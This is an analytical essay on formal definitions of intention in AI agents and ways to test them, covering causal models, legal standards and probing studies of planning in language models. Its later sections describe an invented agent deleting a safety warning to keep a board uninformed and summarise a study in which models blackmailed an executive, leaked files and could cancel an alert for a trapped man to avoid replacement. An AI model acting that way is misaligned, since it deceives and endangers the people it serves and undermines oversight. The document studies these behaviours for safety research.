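They also describe a spy who sends enemy submarines a signal meant to direct them into a minefield. The spy intends the submarines to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if the mines are in the west. If the signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it.

The rule against unnecessary settings can exclude too much. Suppose 60 per cent of users are awake comedy fans, 20 per cent are awake drama fans and 20 per cent are asleep, and the addictive videos carry a penalty of 0.3 per user. The addictive videos are then worth 1.1, against 0.6 for the default feed. Guaranteeing that comedy fans watch raises the default feed to 1.2, which is above 1.1, but guaranteeing that drama fans watch raises it only to 0.8. By the definition, the algorithm did not intend the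 drama fans to watch, although each of them was worth as much to it as a comedy fan. Anybody checking for harm to a small group should therefore repeat the calculation as if the agent were choosing for that group alone.

### Only what the agent believes it causes

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means the outcome happens and would not have happened if the agent had decided differently. If an outcome would be the same in some setting whatever the agent did, fixing it there changes nothing, and step 4 removes that setting. The surgical robot that was trying to save its patient did not intend his death, because in the settings where the operation fails, he would also have died without it.

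The counterfactual test of intention depends on what the agent believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Suzy, who throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. If Suzy has not noticed Billy, she thinks the bottle will break only if she throws, and she can intend to break it. If she knows that Billy will throw if she doesn't, she expects the bottle to break either way. Ward and colleagues' result then implies that she does not intend to break it and must be throwing for some other reason, such as wanting to hit it before Billy does. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of causation, her throw still caused the bottle to break, because the bottle would have stayed whole if she had not thrown and Billy had held back, as he in fact did.

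This makes the definition lenient towards an agent that joins in a harm it is sure others would complete. If the agent joined for payment or to please its allies, the definition counts that as what it intended.

### The path from decision to utility

We can rule out some intentions without any numbers by drawing a diagram of the causal model, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. When Bob burns down his garage, one path runs from the fire to the insurance payment and on to his utility. Another arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car, but no path leads from the car to Bob's utility, so he cannot have intended to damage it.

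Both halves of the path are necessary. Without the first, the agent does not believe it can affect the outcome. Without the second, fixing the outcome never changes the agent's utility, so the outcome never belongs to a smallest sufficient set. In the by-product version of the factory, the path runs from the decision to the poisoning and then to the residents leaving, where it ends. In the displacement version, it continues to output and then to utility, so the system can intend the poisoning only in that version.

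A path does not prove that the agent intended anything. Ward and colleagues show that for any diagram with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations, such as those that make its utility depend entirely on the outcome and the outcome entirely on its decision. Other equations can fit the same diagram and give the opposite answer. Suppose that in the by-product version the factory has to pay a fine of 1 if it poisons the river. A path now runs from the decision through the poisoning and the fine to utility. The fast process falls from 9 to 8, which still beats the standard process at 6. If we guarantee the poisoning and the fine, the standard process falls to 5, so the system still has no reason to switch to it, and the poisoning is a by-product that the system would prefer to avoid.

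*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had already found the same path condition for what it calls an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one if it could gain or lose utility by controlling a variable through its decision. To check, we keep the agent's best policy but give the variable the value that another decision would have produced. The agent has the incentive if this changes expected utility for every optimal policy. In the displacement version, a clean river would lower the fast process's utility from 9 to 5, so the system has an incentive to control the poisoning. In the by-product version without a fine, utility would stay at 9, so the system has no such incentive.

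This calculation removes the harm from the action that the agent chose, while Ward and colleagues' calculation adds the harm to an action that it rejected. The two can differ, as the example with the fine shows. The fast process would be worth 9 instead of 8 if the river stayed clean, so the system has an incentive to control the poisoning, although it does not intend to poison anything. It has a reason to keep the river clean if it could do so without giving up the fast process. A designer can learn from such an incentive that a variable matters to the system, but not in which direction the system would change it.

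The diagram is most useful before anyone builds the system. Everitt and colleagues consider an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns utility from her clicks. The posts also influence her opinions, which affect what she clicks on next. Her later opinions are on a path from the algorithm's decision to its utility, so the algorithm may try to influence them, for instance by showing posts that provoke strong emotions and make her clicks easier to predict. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, but the algorithm cannot change those.

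Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changes in her opinions then no longer affect the algorithm's utility, so it has no incentive to manipulate them. They add that the separate model must predict what the original user would click on. If its training data include the effects of earlier posts, the path from her changed opinions to the algorithm's utility remains. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if it were offered alone.

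Even a successful redesign removes only one kind of manipulation. Everitt and colleagues' definition does not cover side effects, so every optimal policy might still change the user's opinions in the same direction. Designers would have to look for this by-product separately.

The method also requires the right diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that drawing one requires knowing the causal relationships, and that a diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. They think the first problem is less serious when designers chose the system's objective, because many of the arrows follow from that choice. But subjective intention depends on the arrows in the agent's own model. If the algorithm wrongly believes that changing a user's opinions will earn it more predicted clicks, it can intend to change them even if the designers' diagram contains no such path.

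### Separating ends from means

Ward and colleagues' definition does not separate ends from means. Under it, their coffee robot intends both the beans and the coffee, and the calculation does not show that coffee is what the robot was built to pursue. To identify the end, we need the second question from the first section, which asks whether the agent would still have wanted the harm if nothing further had come of it.

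We can also express that question in numbers with the following calculation, which is not from Ward and colleagues' paper.

1. Check that the agent intended the harm.
2. Keep the chosen action and the harm, but give everything that the harm leads to the value it would have had without the harm. Leave in place any utility that the agent gets from the harm itself.
3. Compare the result with the best alternative in the reference set. If the agent would still choose the same action, the harm was an end. If it would switch, it needed the harm as a means.

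In the displacement version of the factory, we keep the fast process and the poisonous river but make the residents stay. Output is then 6 and the cost is still 1, so the fast process's value falls to 5. The standard process is worth 6, so the system drops the fast one, which shows that the poisoning was a means.

Now take a system that gets a utility of 8 from the poisoning itself. Its fast process produces only 5 units and costs 1, so it is worth 5 + 8 − 1 = 12, against 6 for the standard process. If the poisoning were guaranteed either way, the standard process would be worth 6 + 8 = 14 and the system would switch to it, so the system intended the poisoning. If we cut off the poison's further effects, the fast process is still worth 12 and the system keeps it, so the poisoning was an end.

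The difference matters to an engineer who wants a clean river. Suppose she gets permission for the factory to run all night regardless of who lives nearby, which raises the output of the standard process to 10. The displacement system switches to the standard process, because the fast process is worth only 9. If she found a way to raise the standard process to 10 for the other system, it would still poison the river, because doing so is worth 12 to it, and she would have to change what it values to make it stop.

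The first step is essential, as it was with Pat's lecturer. In the by-product version, the fast process is worth 9 whether or not the poison has any further effects, so starting with the second step would make the poisoning look like an end.

A harm can be both an end and a means. Suppose the displacement system gets an extra 2 from the poisoning itself. With the further effects cut off, the fast process is worth 7 and the system keeps it, so the poisoning is an end as well as a means. If the extra is only 0.5, the fast process falls to 5.5 and the system drops it, even though it values the poisoning slightly for itself. Reporting both parts of the poisoning's value is more informative. In the last case, the poisoning adds 4 by increasing output and 0.5 directly.

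Whether an outcome is an end or a means depends on whose utility we use. The hospital in the first section wanted empty beds so that it could treat more patients, but it scored its robot on empty beds. If the robot's utility is that score, an empty bed is an end for the robot and a means for the hospital.

### Ashton's requirements

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) draws on criminal law, mainly in England and the United States, to set requirements for such definitions. The first version listed twelve. Ward and colleagues judge their definition against a later list of seven and claim that it meets all but the one about side effects. This claim is mostly right but needs some qualification.

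| Requirement | Does the definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent foresaw that its action could cause the result | Yes |
| The result need not have been likely | Yes |
| The agent's own beliefs settle what it could foresee | Yes |
| Intention does not depend on success | Yes, if we consider every setting the agent thought possible |
| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | Yes |
| Side effects that are almost certain count as obliquely intended | No |
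| Intending a later result requires a commitment to act later | Only if the agent keeps to its policy |

Ashton warns that if intention depends on the agent's beliefs, an algorithm might avoid intending a crime by misjudging how likely the result is. A factory system that never forecasts the state of the river cannot intend to poison it, and its owners may be willing to leave the forecast out. A 1961 English case instead treated the natural consequences of an act as intended, but the law soon returned to what the accused foresaw. Ashton notes that a judge cannot observe a defendant's thoughts directly, while an expert with access to an algorithm can check what it predicted.

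The qualification about success arises because the definition concerns what an agent intentionally caused in a particular setting. In one version of Ashton's case of the bombed plane, the police have secretly sold the owner a dud bomb. The plane lands safely, so he has not caused its destruction. To recognise the attempt, we have to look at the settings he thought possible, including those in which the bomb explodes and he intentionally destroys the plane.

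Ashton cites the case of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he hoped to achieve by it. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because the bribe was a means that worked only if the mayor took it. The definition is less reliable at identifying ends. It keeps the earlier rule about smallest sets, so it can still miss an end, such as the job the student was studying for, when good grades alone were enough to explain why she studied.

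Ward and colleagues deliberately left out side effects because they were defining direct intention. Ashton thinks the omission matters for algorithms because they are more likely to commit crimes while single-mindedly pursuing something else than by aiming at them. Ashton's own definition of oblique intent covers any result that the agent thinks is almost certain to follow, either from its action or from achieving its aim. The second case covers unreliable weapons. If the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Ashton would exempt an agent whose purpose is to prevent the result it risks, such as a father who throws his child from a burning building to save the child's life.

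Using the two definitions together, we can say that in the by-product version of the factory, the system directly intends the output and obliquely intends the poisoning. This is better than widening direct intention, as Ashton's first definition did by counting a result as aimed at whenever the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. By that rule, the system directly intends the poisoning in both versions of the factory, because it could always have run the standard process. Ashton saw that an algorithm following the rule too strictly might produce a self-driving car that never left the garage, and later dropped the rule.

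Some lawyers doubt that the law needs facts about an agent's inner workings. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent "has never been a simple report on inner mental states". In their view, courts routinely infer or impute intent to decide which acts have legal effect, to allocate blame and to manage risk. If so, a court could treat the poisoning as intentional in both versions of the factory without calculating anything. That may well be the right way to make the owners pay, but the engineer could not learn from it whether permission to run at night would stop the poisoning.

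### When the agent decides more than once

Ward and colleagues meet the commitment requirement by treating the whole policy as one decision, because an agent that has chosen a policy has already settled what it will do later. They restrict the definition to this case and leave models with several decisions to future work. Everitt and colleagues make the same restriction, but point out that assuming a policy for the later decisions can sometimes reduce several decisions to one.

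This works for a system that follows a fixed policy, but not for one that reconsiders. Suppose the displacement system starts the fast process in spring to drive out the neighbours. In autumn, the factory gets permission to run all night whoever lives nearby. The standard process would now produce 10 units, but changing the machinery back would lose 5 of them. The fast process is still worth 9, so the system keeps it and the river stays poisonous. If we now guarantee the poisoning, the standard process is still worth only 5, so the system would still keep the fast process. The poisoning was a means in spring and is a by-product in autumn, although the river has not changed. A single verdict on the whole year would hide this. We should therefore apply the test to each decision as the system saw it at the time. This also fits a requirement in Ashton's longer list that a result counts as intended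 only if the agent intended it when it acted.

An older family of formal definitions represents commitment more directly. These follow Bratman in giving an agent separate beliefs, desires and intentions. As Ashton describes it, a 1990 logic by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defines an intention to act as a goal of having completed the action, and adds a condition that excludes agents who reach their goals by accident. Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning. The frameworks suit a program whose designers explicitly wrote in its goals and plans. For a system that learned its behaviour from data, we would first have to find out whether it has any goals or plans for the logic to describe.

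## Checking that the system has a plan to test

Each version of the test depends on an assumption about the agent. The failure test requires that the agent have a plan and that some result count as success. The belief test requires that the agent's conduct depend on what it expects, and the guarantee test requires that it prefer some results to others consistently enough to rank its options. A pilot who bombs a factory meets all these requirements, but a language model that writes a harmful sentence may meet none of them.

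The test gives a verdict even when the system has no plan. Suppose a software agent deletes a folder that holds a year of records, only because the clean-up scripts in its training data usually end with a deletion. We might call the loss a by-product, because no plan required deleting the records. That label implies that the agent was trying to achieve something else and could have done so without deleting them, so an engineer who believed it would look for a goal that the agent never had.

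### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a definition that we can apply without knowing the system's beliefs or goals. We fix an outcome at the value that the system's conduct would have produced, then see whether the system acts differently. If it does, it behaviourally intended the outcome. The earlier rule about smallest sets still applies, but we no longer need a utility function or a reference set, because the alternative is whatever the system switches to.

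We can distinguish the two factory systems with this behavioural test, but not from records alone. If an inspector runs both systems in a simulation where the river is poisonous whichever process the factory uses, the displacement system switches to the standard process and the by-product system keeps the fast one. The inspector can then classify the poisoning as intended or as a by-product without knowing what either system values.

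Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system meets two conditions:

1. It is robustly optimal, meaning that whatever we change in its environment, it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility available.
2. It departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. If the two are equally good, it follows the alternative.

The proof works because fixing an outcome at the value a policy would have produced anyway does not change how good that policy is. If an optimal system drops the fast process once we guarantee the poisoning, the standard process must now be at least as good as the fast one, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if the guarantee makes the standard process better, an optimal system will switch to it, and we will see the switch.

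The second condition deals with ties. Suppose the fast process in the displacement factory costs nothing extra, so it is worth 10. If the poisoning is guaranteed either way, the standard process is also worth 10. Under the subjective definition, the system intended the poisoning. But an indifferent system might keep using the fast process, and we would see no change.

The behavioural test can give wrong results in both directions when a system fails the first condition. A displacement system that chose its process once and never reviews the choice will keep using the fast process after we guarantee the poisoning, so we will miss its intention. Suppose instead that engineers give the by-product system a rule to run the standard process whenever the river is already poisonous, to avoid making things worse. If we guarantee the poisoning, that system will switch processes, and we will wrongly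 conclude that it intended to poison the river.

The behavioural test changes the real environment, but subjective intention depends on how the system understands that environment. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that we can infer the correct causal model of an environment from the behaviour of a system that adapts to it robustly. For very adaptable systems, this narrows the gap between the environment and the system's understanding of it, but not for a system that adapts badly because it misunderstands its environment.

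### What a thermostat intends

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the boiler in a room at 15. If we hold the room at 20 with an electric heater, the thermostat turns the boiler off, so it intended to warm the room according to the behavioural test. Guaranteeing the boiler's noise doesn't change what the thermostat does, so the noise was a by-product. These classifications predict the thermostat's behaviour quite well, but most people would hesitate to say that it has intentions. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts when we intervene, and say that the definition is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent.

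When Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a language model, they count a response with a different meaning as a change of policy. By that standard, the thermostat changes its policy when it turns the boiler off, even though it follows the same rule throughout (on below 20 degrees, off otherwise).

A better way to exclude the thermostat is to check whether it meets the theorem's conditions. Suppose we prop the window open on a freezing night, so that the room stays at 15 whatever the boiler does. A system that valued warmth and saving fuel would turn the boiler off, or shut the window if it could. The thermostat keeps the boiler burning fuel. It responds to the temperature but not to whether the boiler can change it, and an agent with a plan to warm the room would have to respond to both.

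### Whether language models have intentions

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London warned against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to describe these systems. The best argument for his warning is that a language model is, strictly speaking, a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. That description includes no goal, and a model trained on human writing will produce the language of intention whether or not it has intentions. When a model writes "I wanted to help", we can explain the sentence by the fact that many people have written it before.

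In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) objects to readers who took his earlier paper as a reductionist argument. That paper was about the bare model, which does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, and people now call the larger system a "language model" too. The earlier paper also allowed that a good enough next-token predictor could do many tasks that require intelligence in people. So the earlier paper's warning is a reason not to take a model's words at face value, but it does not rule out that an agent with tools, memory and a task has a plan.

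In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) also deny that current AI agents have intentions in the way that humans do. They worry that if liability depends on intention, nobody will be liable for what the agents do. They therefore propose objective standards, which do not depend on the agent's state of mind, and hold that the law should be concerned with the people who design, deploy and use AI. By contrast, Gervais and Nay list factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

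Ayres and Balkin's proposal is attractive for deciding who pays because courts would not have to wait for philosophers to agree, and a company could not escape liability by building a system whose goals nobody can identify. But the proposal doesn't help an engineer predict what the system will do after a repair.

Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind think that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. We treat other people in roughly this way. We can conclude that a colleague wants to catch a train, for example, without examining her brain. By ascribing an intention, we also learn something that we could not get from a list of past actions. If an agent intends to get a shipment out, we can expect it to look for another door when the usual one is locked.

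In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that even a model's new sentences may inherit their meaning from human writing, as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original. They then argue that this idea faces a separate problem when a model refers to something new.

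Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that behaviour is rarely enough to decide which goal to attribute to a system. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only the protein in it, and may want to eat it now or save it for later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. They add that the calculations can become intractable when agents respond to one another.

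Their objection resembles the closeness problem, and we can deal with much of it the same way. If two descriptions of the goal predict different behaviour, we can test them by swapping the cheese and watching what the mouse does. If they predict the same behaviour in every case we care about, we can report the verdict under both. This does not show that the mouse has one true goal, but the engineer does not need to show that.

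Other researchers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model had to stack two blocks into the tallest tower it could. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres and the model builds towers of 16. Suppose also that, when asked only to measure blocks, it is accurate enough that it could have built towers of 17. It then scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures less accurately can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

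The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025, with 30 runs per task at each of three numbers of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Newer models may do better. The score does not identify a system's goal, since the researchers supply the goal, but a low score is a reason for caution about the behavioural test. If a system does not use its full abilities to pursue its goal, its behaviour may not change when we guarantee an outcome, even if that outcome was the reason it acted.

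### Looking for plans inside models

Behaviour that looks planned may be improvised. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that improvises writes the second line word by word and picks a rhyme when it reaches the end, while a model that plans picks "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads up to it. A model counts as planning only if it represents the later word early on and that representation influences the words in between.

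Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call these two effects forward planning, where the representation causes the model to produce the later word, and backward planning, where it causes the model to prepare for that word. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The largest model got "an" right more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the internal features representing the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed to use it.

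The same models planned less when they completed couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines and altered the features that represented the rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote before the rhyme set it up no better than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning. An earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues found both forward and backward planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

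Finding a plan inside a model does not show that the model is using it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict a couplet's rhyme from the state at the line break, before the second line began. The probes found information about the rhyme in the largest models of all three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions by Gemma-3-27B (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78, from only five pairs of prompts). It had almost no effect on the other 13 models, most of which still relied on the last word of the first line.

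*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well a model's internal states predict its later tokens. The predictions were much worse for tokens further ahead and improved as the context grew. But predicting later tokens from internal states does not show that the model is acting on a plan.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the shortest path were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress,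 as in many games.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one, so many of the agent's failures may have come from a false picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. A probe applied to the agent's internal state after it had reasoned in writing could predict its next move 66.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves only 7.3 per cent of the time, although chance would give about 0.1 per cent. Altering the internal state at a single layer did not change the agent's moves, so the experiment does not show whether the agent used the plans the probes found.

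Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and planning improved with size in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments. Weak planning in these models is therefore poor evidence of how well the largest systems plan. An agent may also keep its plan in its written reasoning, so it would not need to hold five moves in its internal state at once.

### When to run the test

Four signs suggest that a piece of conduct follows a plan:

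- The system drops a step when the step is no longer useful, as the grid agent usually ignored the key when there was no door.
- It finds another way to the same result when we block the first.
- It stops, or asks for help, when nothing it can do would bring the result about.
- Altering its internal representation of a later result changes what it does on the way there.

The thermostat shows only the first sign, so we should look for at least one of the others before running the test. Counting repeated attempts is not enough to show persistence because, as Everitt and Gârbacea's team point out, a language model can get stuck producing the same output.

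If we have good evidence that the conduct followed no plan, the verdict on any harm it caused should be "no answer", a fourth verdict alongside end, means and by-product. "No answer" means that there was no plan for the harm to belong to, and more evidence about the system's goals would not change that. If the system had a plan but we can't tell whether the plan needed the harm, we should say instead that the evidence is insufficient.

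The verdict applies to a piece of conduct, not to the whole system. Suppose picking up the key in the grid sets off an alarm. When the door is there, the agent needs the key, and the alarm is a by-product of fetching it. If the agent still picks up the key when the door is gone, we should check whether it is after the key itself. If it looks for another route when we block its path to the key, and stops when we hand it the key, getting the key may be an end, and we can run the test. If it only drifts towards nearby keys, the verdict on the alarm is "no answer". Unlocking the door in advance would prevent the alarm if the agent fetches the key only to open the door, but an agent that drifts towards keys would still set it off until somebody retrained the agent or took the key away.

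## Testing a system by changing what is already settled

When we can run a system many times in a simulation, we can guarantee a harm and watch whether the system changes course. We can also prevent the harm, or let it happen but make it useless to the system. Each change takes away a different reason for acting. By comparing the results, we can often tell whether the harm is an end, a means or a by-product without knowing in advance what the system values.

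### Five versions of one scenario

Suppose that an AI agent runs a company's email and has instructions to get a supplier's contract approved. A safety inspector emails the board a warning about the supplier. In many runs, the agent deletes the warning before anyone on the board has read it. The deletion is the act we want to explain, and the harm is that the board goes into Friday's meeting without having seen the warning. The procedure has five steps:

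1. Record the baseline. We run the scenario as it stands and count how often the agent deletes the warning.
2. Make the harm certain whatever the agent does. We add a notice saying that a faulty filter will hold the inspector's email back from the board until Monday.
3. Rule the harm out. The notice says instead that every board member has read a printed copy of the warning.
4. Let the harm occur but stop it serving the further goal. The notice says that a committee, whose members have all read the warning, will decide on the contract instead of the board.
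5. Mention the harm without settling it. The notice says that board members sometimes miss emails before a meeting.

The mention changes almost nothing about what the agent can achieve, so if the agent behaves differently, the wording is probably responsible. Without this version, we couldn't tell whether the notice about the filter affected the agent's behavior by settling the harm or just by drawing attention to it.

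It is easy to change more than we meant to. If the notice said that the board's email was down altogether, the agent could no longer send the board its own arguments for the contract, and it might give up on the task. When we rule the harm out, the agent must still be able to delete the email, in case it wanted the storage space. When we stop the harm from helping, the agent must still be able to win the contract some other way. If we cancelled the contract, deletions meant to help win it would stop, whether or not they depended on keeping the board uninformed.

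The agent also has to believe the notice. We can check this by asking it in separate runs whether the board will see the warning, since asking in the main runs might affect what it does. We should also decide in advance what counts as a deletion, including failed attempts, and have someone count them without knowing which version each run came from.

### What each kind of harm should look like

The table gives the pattern we would expect from a system that understands its situation and acts on it consistently.

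| Version | End | Means | By-product | Effect the system relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm certain anyway | Act becomes rare | Act becomes rare | No change | No change |
| Harm ruled out | Act becomes rare | Act becomes rare | No change | Act becomes rare |
| Harm occurs but no longer helps | No change | Act becomes rare | No change | Act becomes rare |
| Harm only mentioned | No change | No change | No change | No change |

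If the agent deletes the warning to win the board's vote, the harm is a means, and the agent has no reason to delete the warning in any version where what the board will know is already settled or the decision is no longer the board's. If the agent wants an uninformed board for its own sake, the harm is an end, and the agent would keep deleting the warning after the committee took over the decision. If the agent deletes every email with a large attachment to save space, the harm is a by-product, and the agent would delete the warning in every version.

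The last column fits the quarry company from earlier, which relied on its dust to drive the neighbours out before they could sue. It would not have opened the quarry if the neighbours could have sued just as easily after moving away.

The by-product column needs the most care, because a system that acts from habit, or has two reasons that are each sufficient, would produce the same pattern. Before we call the harm a by-product, we should find a change that stops the deletions. If we think the agent wants storage space, we can give it plenty and see whether it leaves the warning alone. If we suspect two reasons, we can remove both at once. If the system dislikes the by-product, ruling the harm out could make the act more common.

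### An invented result

Suppose we run three versions 200 times each. The agent deletes the warning in 120 of the baseline runs (60 per cent) and in 24 runs (12 per cent) when the harm is certain. In the third version, an unrelated outcome is certain (the notice says that the car park will be closed on Friday whatever the agent does), and the agent deletes the warning in 114 runs (57 per cent).

We can estimate how far chance might have affected each difference with the usual approximate 95 per cent interval for two independent rates:

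difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200)

For the baseline and the version in which the harm is certain, the square root is √(0.0012 + 0.00053), or about 0.042. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.08, so the difference is 48 percentage points, plus or minus 8.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline minus harm certain | 48 | 40 to 56 |
| Baseline minus unrelated outcome certain | 3 | −7 to 13 |
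| Unrelated outcome certain minus harm certain | 45 | 37 to 53 |

The last comparison is the most useful, because in both versions the agent reads a notice that something will happen whatever it does. The gap of 45 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The notice about the car park may have had a small effect of its own, since the interval runs from an increase of 7 points in deletions to a reduction of 13. We would need about 2,100 runs of each version for the interval around a difference of 3 points to exclude zero. But even a reduction of 13 points would be far smaller than the one we saw when the harm was certain.

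These results count against the harm being a by-product, but they don't show whether it was an end or a means. To find out, we need the version with the committee. If the agent still deletes the warning in about 60 per cent of runs, the board's ignorance looks like an end, and if the rate falls to about 12 per cent, it looks like a means. We also need the version that only mentions the harm, because the notice about the filter refers to the inspector's email and might remind the agent that deleting safety warnings is wrong.

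The agent may have made the 24 deletions that remain when the harm is certain because it missed the notice, had another reason, or acted out of habit. We also can't tell which of the 120 baseline deletions were intentional, because the rates describe how the agent tends to behave in the scenario, not what happened in any one run.

The intervals also cover only the random variation between runs of this one scenario. We learn little about what the agent would do in a hospital or a bank from running the same story 200 times, so it is usually better to spread the runs over many stories with the same causal structure.

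### Coins, ambulances and bananas

The earliest demonstrations were much simpler. Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural definition to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro di Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on such levels and found that it ignored the coin when they moved it. Even with the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the definition it intended to get the coin.

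On the normal levels, both agents would run right and pick up the coin, so we could not tell them apart. Moving the coin doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, because the agent still has to touch it. The experiment is closer to watching whether a pilot follows his target when it moves. Ward and colleagues also point out that a full check would cover every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which is not feasible.

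Ward and colleagues then tried the definition on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help, since it changed its advice once help was certain.

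In another case, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When he asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It simply agreed if he suggested a banana himself, but kept hinting if he suggested an apple, so it had not been trying to make him say "apple". They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after he had said "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get him to say "monkey" as a means to "banana", and once he had, it moved on to "banana".

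In the last case, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, since it stopped once he claimed to know.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have realised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case the extra sentence changed its understanding. Or it may have already known but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user said "C-4" openly, in which case the sentence changed its goals. They allow that, if the second explanation is right, GPT-4 may have meant to instruct the user the first time. But the refusal isn't good evidence of that, because the extra sentence did more than settle what the user knew.

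It would help to test a version in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused just as often, the name alone would be enough to explain the refusal. In separate runs, we could ask GPT-4 what the French text describes, to find out whether it understood the text before anyone named the explosive. Ward and colleagues show only one reply for each prompt, so we would also need repeated runs to know how reliable any of these changes were.

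### Conflict, threats and a man in danger

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put language models in charge of email at invented companies. The models could blackmail an executive in some scenarios and leak confidential files to a competitor in others. The researchers varied whether the company's aims conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the company was about to replace the model. Both the conflict and the threat of replacement made harmful behaviour more common.

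This is good evidence that the models responded to their situation. But without the threat of replacement, the model loses its motive while the harm remains unsettled, so this isn't one of the changes in our table. If blackmail becomes rarer without the threat, we learn that the threat mattered, but not which part of the harm the model needed.

The distinction matters most in the study's scenario with a lethal outcome. The executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. We would learn little about the model's intention by changing the scenario so that he would die anyway. Cancelling the alert does almost nothing except keep help away, so a model would have little reason to cancel it once nobody could save him, whatever it had intended in the original scenario.

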